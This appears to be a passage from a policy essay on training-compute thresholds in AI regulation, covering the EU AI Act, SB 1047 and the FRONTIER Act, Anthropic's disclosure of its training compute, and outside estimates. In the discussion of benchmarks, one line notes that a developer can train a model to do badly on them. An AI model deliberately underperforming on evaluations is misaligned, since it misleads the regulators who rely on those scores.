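They give reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Regulators can assess only so many models, and society may adapt to abilities that once seemed dangerous, which are reasons to raise it. In 2025 they recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They also considered tying it to the largest known run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Such a threshold would update automatically, but a leading laboratory could move it for everyone by choosing what to disclose.

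| Law or bill | What officials can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The 10^25 threshold and the benchmarks that supplement it | No deadline for a change |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The compute threshold, from 2027 | The $100 million figure only rose with inflation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Increases only |

The Commission has the widest power, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to using it, according to Bertuzzi. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of the threshold at least every two years. Officials would have to publish a decision on whether to raise it, and could not lower it. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations at one review would take about 1.1 × 10^25 at a review two years later.

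Pistillo and Villalobos recount that an earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have accounted for improvements in algorithms without any review. But developers would have had to predict their models' scores before training, and the legislature dropped the clause.

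According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that it will cover start-ups far from the frontier. On 30 November, Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

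### What outsiders got wrong

Four days later Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The strongest Claude models may have taken more than 10^26, so Sacks could still be right about them. But the public debate over where to set the threshold had relied on guesses about training compute.

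Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, revised his guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a reply to backslashN. He had thought they took about 3 × 10^26 operations in the 8-bit format, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now guesses about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, which would perform roughly a quarter as many operations. He also lowered his assumptions about utilisation and about how much text the models were trained on for their size. The same choices affect a developer's own count, and an outsider has to guess all of them.

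The disclosure weakens the check based on performance. A regulator that had inferred compute from how well Claude models performed would have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting when it had only trained efficiently. And a developer that had used 3 × 10^26 operations could now report 9 × 10^25, say that its algorithms were as good as Anthropic's, and be believed. Records from inside the company or from its cloud provider therefore matter more.

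According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss strong models if used alone, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Anthropic expects a threshold of 10^25 to affect it more than most other developers because it believes it trains more efficiently.

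### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability was uncertain and changing, and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. She also objected that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific justification, and that the rules didn't say how to count newer designs. Training compute, she added, leaves out data quality and techniques that improve models. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, asking whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks regardless of its cost and compute.

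Erben and colleagues answer most of these points. They agree that a threshold needs a stated reason, and theirs is to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer study. Their replies on measurement are also fair, although their proposed conventions would still leave a run like the example in doubt. They respond to the weak link between compute and capability by saying that compute is only a first filter and that the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities warrant it.

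That reply works only for harmless models that exceed the threshold, which a later assessment can clear after some paperwork. Nobody is required to examine a dangerous model that falls below it. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this second error is becoming more common, and the usual remedy is to lower the threshold and examine more models, as Anthropic proposes. Sacks is right that this would burden smaller firms, though lighter duties for them would meet part of the objection.

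The available substitutes also have problems. Benchmarks measure ability directly, but nobody can run them before training, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories commit to limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure that does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

A developer's total spending does not depend on how efficient any one run was. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $192 million at October's transaction price, or 2% of that quarter's spending. Even if only a fifth of the quarter's spending went on development,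 that fifth would exceed the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold. But the bill applies its spending test only to developers with a model above 10^26 operations, so a company that reached the frontier without such a model would be exempt no matter how much it spent.
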